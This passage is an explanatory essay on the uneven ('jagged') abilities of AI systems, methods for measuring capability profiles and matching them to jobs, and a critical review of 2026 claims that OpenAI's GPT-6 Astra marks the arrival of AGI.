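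One Useful Thing recounts a subtler argument from the writer Tomas Pueyo that jaggedness will fade in importance. AI may always be worse at some things than at others, but its abilities are growing quickly while human ability is nearly fixed. If a model eventually outperforms the best humans even at its weakest skill, its unevenness will no longer matter to anyone deciding whether to use it.

Toner and Pueyo are partly talking about different things, as METR's figures illustrate. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 100 minutes in programming and two minutes in computer use, and both double every four months. After two years the horizons are about 107 hours and two hours. One is still 50 times the other, so the model is as uneven as before, but it can now do many computer tasks that it used to fail. At this rate, computer use reaches any given horizon about 23 months after programming does.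 A company planning to replace a department needs to know whether the model still can't do some of the department's work during those months.

A small weakness is often the bottleneck that keeps an AI from completing a task on its own. Mollick's One Useful Thing describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable software, reproduced and updated 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, which would traditionally take one person about 12 years. It was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or write to researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them. Mollick expects companies to concentrate on such bottlenecks, and fixing one may make many tasks possible at once.

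So far, weaknesses seem to fade quickly once developers can measure them. Contest mathematics was once a famous weakness of language models and is now one of their strengths, and the original ARC puzzles went from nearly impossible to nearly solved. Toner's finance manager is a better example of where weaknesses may last, because no benchmark contains the unwritten rules of one university. This supports her view for the next few years, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit, and she doesn't claim one.

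### Jagged compared with whom

"Jagged" describes a comparison with people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make the comparison explicit in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They cut off results beyond 3 in either direction so that one extreme strength doesn't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the results across tasks. A model with the same result on every task has an index of 0, however far above or below people it is.

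| Model | Contest mathematics | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two results. It fell because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics. Morris and colleagues use the figures to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to show much more.

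The index depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics average comes from people who take a difficult contest, while the puzzle average comes from a more ordinary group. If Gemini 3 Pro were compared with typical adults, it would probably reach the cut-off of 3 in mathematics, and its index would rise to 1.27. The cut-off can also hide unevenness as models improve. A model 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 10 above on another would have both scores capped at 3, so its index would be 0, the same as a perfectly even model's.

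Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of many people because people have uneven skills too. But the average profile is much more even than any real person's. If people's scores on the two tasks follow a normal distribution and correlate 0.5, about 7% of people will be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro (an index of 0.91), and about 0.3% will be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.50). A published index would be more informative if it included the range for individual people.

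People would look jagged on a scale built around machines. In the earlier example of three models and a person, the models averaged 60 on one test and 10 on the other, and the person scored 50 on both. Measured against the models, the person is 0.4 standard deviations below average on the first test and almost 10 standard deviations above average on the second. After the cut-off, the person's index is 1.70, higher than either Gemini model's, even though the person's two scores are equal. An engineer who knew only computers might be puzzled by a person who can recognise a friend from behind but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head.

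So a jagged profile is not in itself a sign of low intelligence. It is still useful to know about, because AI systems are now judged by job descriptions, exams and safety checks that people wrote for minds like their own. An employer can usually assume that someone who writes a clear report has also read the interview notes. The consultants' experiment shows that this assumption can fail badly with AI.

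Part of the complaint also holds on any scale, human or not. The size of five kiwis doesn't affect how many there are, so a system that gives different answers to the two versions is inconsistent.

### Rating what a task demands

If human difficulty is a poor guide to which tasks a model will fail, tasks can instead be described by the abilities they require. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use 18 scales for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, since published in *Nature*. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale starts at 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, and has written descriptions of each level up to "5 or above".

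GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions on which no other demand is rated higher, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, so it should answer half the questions at that level and many more at level 2.

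This separates ability from performance. Llama got 62% of those science questions right. If an examiner added enough copies of the level 5 questions, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding new models to the study wouldn't change the ability estimate either, whereas it can change a general factor or a score on the Epoch index.

A hypothetical system has an ability of 4.2 in quantitative reasoning and 2.1 in modelling other minds. Its chance of success on a task is σ(1.5 × (ability − demand)), where σ is the S-shaped function used in the Epoch index and demand is the highest demand the task makes.

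| Task | Quantitative demand | Mind-modelling demand | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the cost of a long journey | 3 | 0 | 86% |
| Predict where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while she was away | 0 | 4 | 5% |

The system should nearly always succeed at the first task and nearly always fail the second. On a benchmark split equally between the two, it would score about 46%, which is far from its chance of success on either task. The profile also explains the failure and suggests that more arithmetic practice wouldn't help with the task about Sally.

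Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical model for each AI system to estimate, from a question's demands, the chance that the system will answer correctly. These predictions are reportedly about 88% accurate for systems such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a system that answers 80% of questions correctly, so a comparison with other prediction methods is more informative than the accuracy figure alone. On familiar kinds of question, the demand ratings separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives and gave more realistic probabilities. On tasks and benchmarks left out of the training, they did substantially better than the alternatives.

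The scale for length addresses a problem with tests that require several successes at once. Getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it requires no more mathematical ability.

The profiles also provide evidence about the causes of jaggedness. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while models trained to reason at length improved at mathematics, logic and, more surprisingly, modelling other minds. Different training therefore changes a model's relative strengths as well as its overall level of ability.

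The method still relies on people to decide what makes a question demanding. Counting the r's in "strawberry" would rate near zero on almost any scale a person would think of, but language models used to get it wrong because they process text in chunks, not letter by letter. A profile can't predict failures that depend on something its scales don't describe. Levels also aren't comparable across scales. The invented system's 4.2 in mathematics and 2.1 in understanding people don't prove that it is better at mathematics, because nobody has shown that level 4 is equally hard on both scales. A chart of all 18 abilities may look jagged partly because of how the researchers wrote the descriptions.

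### Matching profiles to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied the idea to employment in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They compare assessing an AI to assessing a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres predicts her next jump better than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was.

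Researchers profiled six AI systems on about 19,500 benchmark questions and asked 410 employees, in jobs from warehouse work to programming, what their work required. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, designed an imaginary robot helper by choosing five abilities and dividing 100 points among them.

The suitability score is a mean of the system's abilities, weighted by the points each ability has for the activity. Prunty and colleagues normally use a geometric mean, so a weakness in an important ability lowers the score sharply. For example, a system with an ability of 2 in memory and 8 in language would score 2^0.6 × 8^0.4, or about 3.5, on an activity with 60 points on memory and 40 on language. It would score about 6.1 on an activity with 20 points on memory and 80 on language. An ability with no points has no effect, so deafness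 wouldn't lower an accountant's score on a task that doesn't need hearing.

The systems' performance varied more across abilities than across model families, so they had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. One would expect this if jaggedness comes mainly from data and training methods that companies share. The employees' activities also required much the same core abilities.

The score is less informative than the high jump comparison suggests. Employees said how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required, so the score can't show whether a system is capable enough. A system could rank as the most suitable of the six and still fail at the job. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the score only to choose which tasks to try out first.

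They also had to drop two of their original 18 abilities because the two models that rated the questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, didn't agree on how much of each ability the questions required. One was attention and impulse control, and the other was prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later. An assistant's profile therefore wouldn't show whether it is likely to forget to send an invoice on Friday, which would be a problem in almost any office.

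## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that general intelligence has arrived

In September 2026, two prominent people announced that AGI had arrived, both referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Any such announcement has to reduce a system's whole range of abilities to a single yes-or-no judgment.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented the model to reporters on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he suggested that people might eventually see it as the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualifies, then added, "I think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief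 Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* quotes his post, which also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 were coming. Both companies profit from such a claim, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make the claim false.

Neither man named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Brockman's own statements were more hedged than the headlines. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", which is partly a prediction about how people will use the term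 "AGI".

Huang and Brockman had both been more specific earlier in the year, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Huang said that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building a company like Nvidia. Brockman said OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, and expected a system with uneven abilities that could still do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Brockman's description is close to a usable definition, and Astra's results can be compared with it.

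### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which has a research conference and journal, compared Astra's public results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found that none of these tests is generally accepted.

The direct evidence came mostly from recent benchmarks. ARC Prize had tested Astra independently on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had published its own results for mathematics, computer use, coding and professional work. The Society relied on earlier GPT models for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Evidence from an older model is weaker than it may seem, because a newer model isn't better at everything. Training that makes a model a more careful office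 assistant could easily make it worse at passing for a person.

The Society says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed aspects of general intelligence. Older proposals include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine goes into an unfamiliar kitchen and makes coffee. A language model can't attempt this without a robot body, so the missing result matters only if general intelligence includes physical skill. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines must be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do. This test is closer to what OpenAI sells, but passing it would take far more than a set of benchmark scores.

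In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI says an unreleased internal model, more capable than Astra, produced the proof. Astra helped formalise and verify it afterwards, and the result still needed independent scrutiny.

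The same problem came up on 6 October, when OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or disclosed how often the model failed. He allowed that the new system might be a real step towards AGI, but said that outsiders couldn't tell whether its ability extended beyond mathematics. Huang's claim was about Astra, and a company's models can do more between them than any one can alone.

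### Goal achievement

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the best score Astra reached at any level of reasoning effort. These results are most relevant to the definition of intelligence as goal achievement.

| Test | Type of work | Astra | Best other model listed | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | Claude Opus 5, 70.2% | Partial credit; only tasks that work offline |
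| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 41.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 31.4% | Not explained on the launch page |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding and other work through typed commands | 57.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% | In earlier versions, a task counted only if it passed every automatic check |

Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't the share of tasks that Astra finished. If every task had ten equal steps, a system that always completed seven of them would score 70% without finishing any task. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, but the similarity to Astra's score is a coincidence, since the newer version has different tasks and scoring.

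These scores fall well short of the standard Brockman had described earlier in the year, which was "almost any" intellectual task on a computer. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because benchmark designers choose difficult tasks and Astra presumably does better on ordinary ones. But anyone who used Astra for work like AutomationBench's would have to check much of what it produced.

In Legg and Hutter's terms, Astra achieves goals in a far wider range of environments than Deep Blue or AlphaZero. But neither their scale nor the launch page gives a point at which general intelligence begins. The launch page compares Astra with five other models and gives no human scores. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, it lists Astra at 61.2, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and two other Claude models. Astra also scores lower than Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last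 Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with 57.2% to Fable's 65.0% when both can use tools. A threshold that Astra passes and Fable 5.1 fails would be hard to justify from these figures.

### Learning speed and understanding

The evidence for Astra is strongest on learning speed, if speed is measured in actions. With OpenAI's memory system, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. The AI researcher Joscha Bach looks instead at how much a system has read. He tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still learn and reason much better. Astra falls far short of that standard, because models of its kind learn from more text than anyone could read.

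To be useful in most jobs, Astra also has to retain what it learns. The Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman answered that whether a system stores its memories in its parameters or in notes is a detail, as long as it adapts to the user. An experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search what it saw earlier. Notes are enough if they keep Astra from repeating on Friday a mistake that a user corrected on Monday. That requires Astra to write down the right thing and find it again, and its ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't show how reliably it would do so over months of work.

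The launch results don't include a test of understanding like the potemkin studies, in which a model has to explain an idea and then use it in several ways. ARC Prize's games provide some indirect evidence, since a system that often wins in few moves has probably worked out a good part of the rules.

Astra's work on prime numbers is better evidence, because nobody had proved the results before. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped reduce it to 186. Astra also improved a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. If the proofs are correct, Astra can apply ideas from number theory to new cases rather than only recall memorised answers. "Helped" leaves it unclear how much people contributed to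 the first result, and neither result shows that Astra understands a contract or a family argument equally well.

### Which human?

Whether Astra has reached the human level also depends on which humans it is compared with. Published standards range from an ordinary employee to all people together.

| Reference human | Published standard | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: equivalent to a median person you could hire as a co-worker | Arguable |
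| Well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues: at least as versatile and proficient as such an adult | Unproven, with lasting memory the main doubt |
| Strong professional | Expert level in *Levels of AGI*: 90th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks | Met in some fields, unproven for most tasks |
| All experts combined | The Tribune: matches or surpasses people at any intellectual task | Not met |

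Some standards are stricter than "most tasks" and apply to every occupation. Katja Grace and colleagues, for example, surveyed AI researchers about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. OpenAI's charter is a little more lenient, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. A score of 41.4% on professional tasks supports her view, although nobody has shown how well that benchmark represents the economy.

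Because the definition in The Tribune covers "any task", it compares AI with the best people at every intellectual task, even though it sounds like a comparison with an ordinary person. Nobody meets that standard, since the best chess player isn't also the best surgeon.

In mathematics, whether Astra is above human level depends on which humans it is compared with. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level problems. Most adults would score about zero, and even a good research mathematician would probably do much worse than Astra, because the problems come from many specialities. But all mathematicians together would score 100%, since someone had to know the answer to each problem to set it.

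If everyone can do a task, it doesn't matter which human an AI is compared with. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If he is right, Astra falls short of even the median adult under any standard that requires success at every task. It could still meet a standard that lets strength in research mathematics make up for such failures.

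Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He is comparing it with an experienced AI researcher, a demanding standard for a machine that is supposed to resemble people in general.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level of ability. He considers early language models general because users could ask them to attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even though they did many of them badly. By his definition, AGI arrived years before Astra. This is a reasonable use of "general", but it means a system can be AGI and still be useless for most jobs.

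Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to include, how to combine the results or what resources to allow. Majumdar therefore calls "human-level intelligence" a "sociological comparison". In this view, a claim of AGI is neither true nor false until it specifies a family of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and limits on time, data and computing.

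Even with all of this specified, a small change in the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict. Suppose a system scores 95 on 90% of tasks and 10 on the rest, for an average of 86.5. Another of Majumdar's measures is the highest score that a system reaches on all but a chosen share of tasks. If that share is 10%, the system gets 95. If the tasks it does badly on grow to 11% of the total, the same system's average falls only to about 85.7, but its score on the other measure drops from 95 to 10.

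Majumdar goes too far if this argument is meant to show that every comparison with people is meaningless. "Tall" has no fixed reference group either, but a person who is taller than everyone in the room is tall by any standard that matters there. Similarly, we can say that Astra is better than most adults at research mathematics without specifying a complete distribution of tasks. The argument is much stronger against an unqualified claim that AGI has arrived, because whether that claim is true depends on the details it leaves out.

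### The case that AGI was already here

Seven months before Astra, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that existing language models had human-level intelligence. They called the evidence "clear" in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes their definition of general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. Clear examples of intelligence determine how much breadth and depth is sufficient.

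Chen and colleagues' best argument is that machines should be judged by the same standard as people. People can't observe one another's thoughts, so they judge someone's intelligence by what that person says and does. They don't require perfection, and they still consider an excellent lawyer intelligent after learning that she is hopeless at arithmetic. On this view, a list of things that a model can't do isn't enough to disqualify it, because one could make such a list for any person.

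Some of their evidence is weaker than this argument. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an excerpt from the comment, begins with a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who ran the test, had told the model to play a particular kind of person. Without that instruction, judges took it for the human only 36% of the time. The comment's other examples, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with proving new theorems, are harder to explain as a convincing impersonation.

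Salvaggio objects that engineers design language models to produce the signs people associate with intelligence, so using those signs as evidence of intelligence is circular. This is a strong objection to the Turing test, because a model trained on human writing should sound human whether or not it can reason. The objection is much weaker when the evidence is a proof of a theorem, because copying the style of a proof doesn't make the proof correct.

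The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were equivalent. A model could have broad abilities of reasonable depth and still fall short of a published standard for AGI, as GPT-5 did when it scored 57% on the AGI Score.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the fullest reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that equating it with benchmark results has weakened the term. They add that models with high scores may fail when conditions change slightly. They cite, for example, medical tests in which models still answered correctly after researchers removed information the questions required, but became unstable after other minor changes.

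Like Block with his lookup machine, they point out that similar answers can come from different processes. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models usually still gave confident ratings. This is good evidence that agreement on a test can hide differences that matter elsewhere. It doesn't show that the models lacked intelligence, because a person can be both intelligent and overconfident.

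Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that few firms report meaningful returns. Companies can be slow to adopt a capable system, and some of the workplace studies they cite date from 2023, long before Astra.

Neither side of this debate supports the claim that AGI arrived with Astra in particular. If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI was already here in February. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would want evidence of reliability in unfamiliar situations, which most of Astra's launch scores don't provide. Anyone who dates its arrival to September needs a standard that earlier models failed and Astra met.

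### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus replied to Huang within hours that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He also referred to ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024 about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. In brief, an AI would have to:

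1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
2. read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
3. write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert
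7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. convert any mathematical proof from ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

The list is more varied than most benchmarks, and several tasks would expose weaknesses that an ordinary person would notice at once. But the tasks require very different levels of human ability. Most adults can follow a film, a competent lawyer can write a brief without inventing cases, and hardly anyone wins a Nobel Prize. Only seven of the tasks don't call for prize-winning work, so a system that succeeds at eight must do such work in at least one, and almost no human would pass.

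Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. It also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate away from the AGI definition he helped Hendrycks and colleagues write. That accusation is unfair, because the bet came before both the definition and Astra. The criticism of the tasks is sound, because a system could fall short of eight and still be more capable than most people, but a system that succeeded at eight would have shown very broad ability.

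Astra's published results bear on only a few of the ten tasks. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is a promising sign for the last task, but that task covers any proof. Its success in ARC-AGI-3's small turn-based games is relevant to learning video games, though commercial games often require fast reactions and an understanding of complicated three-dimensional scenes. Its coding scores show that it can finish many technical tasks, but that is a much lower standard than writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug.
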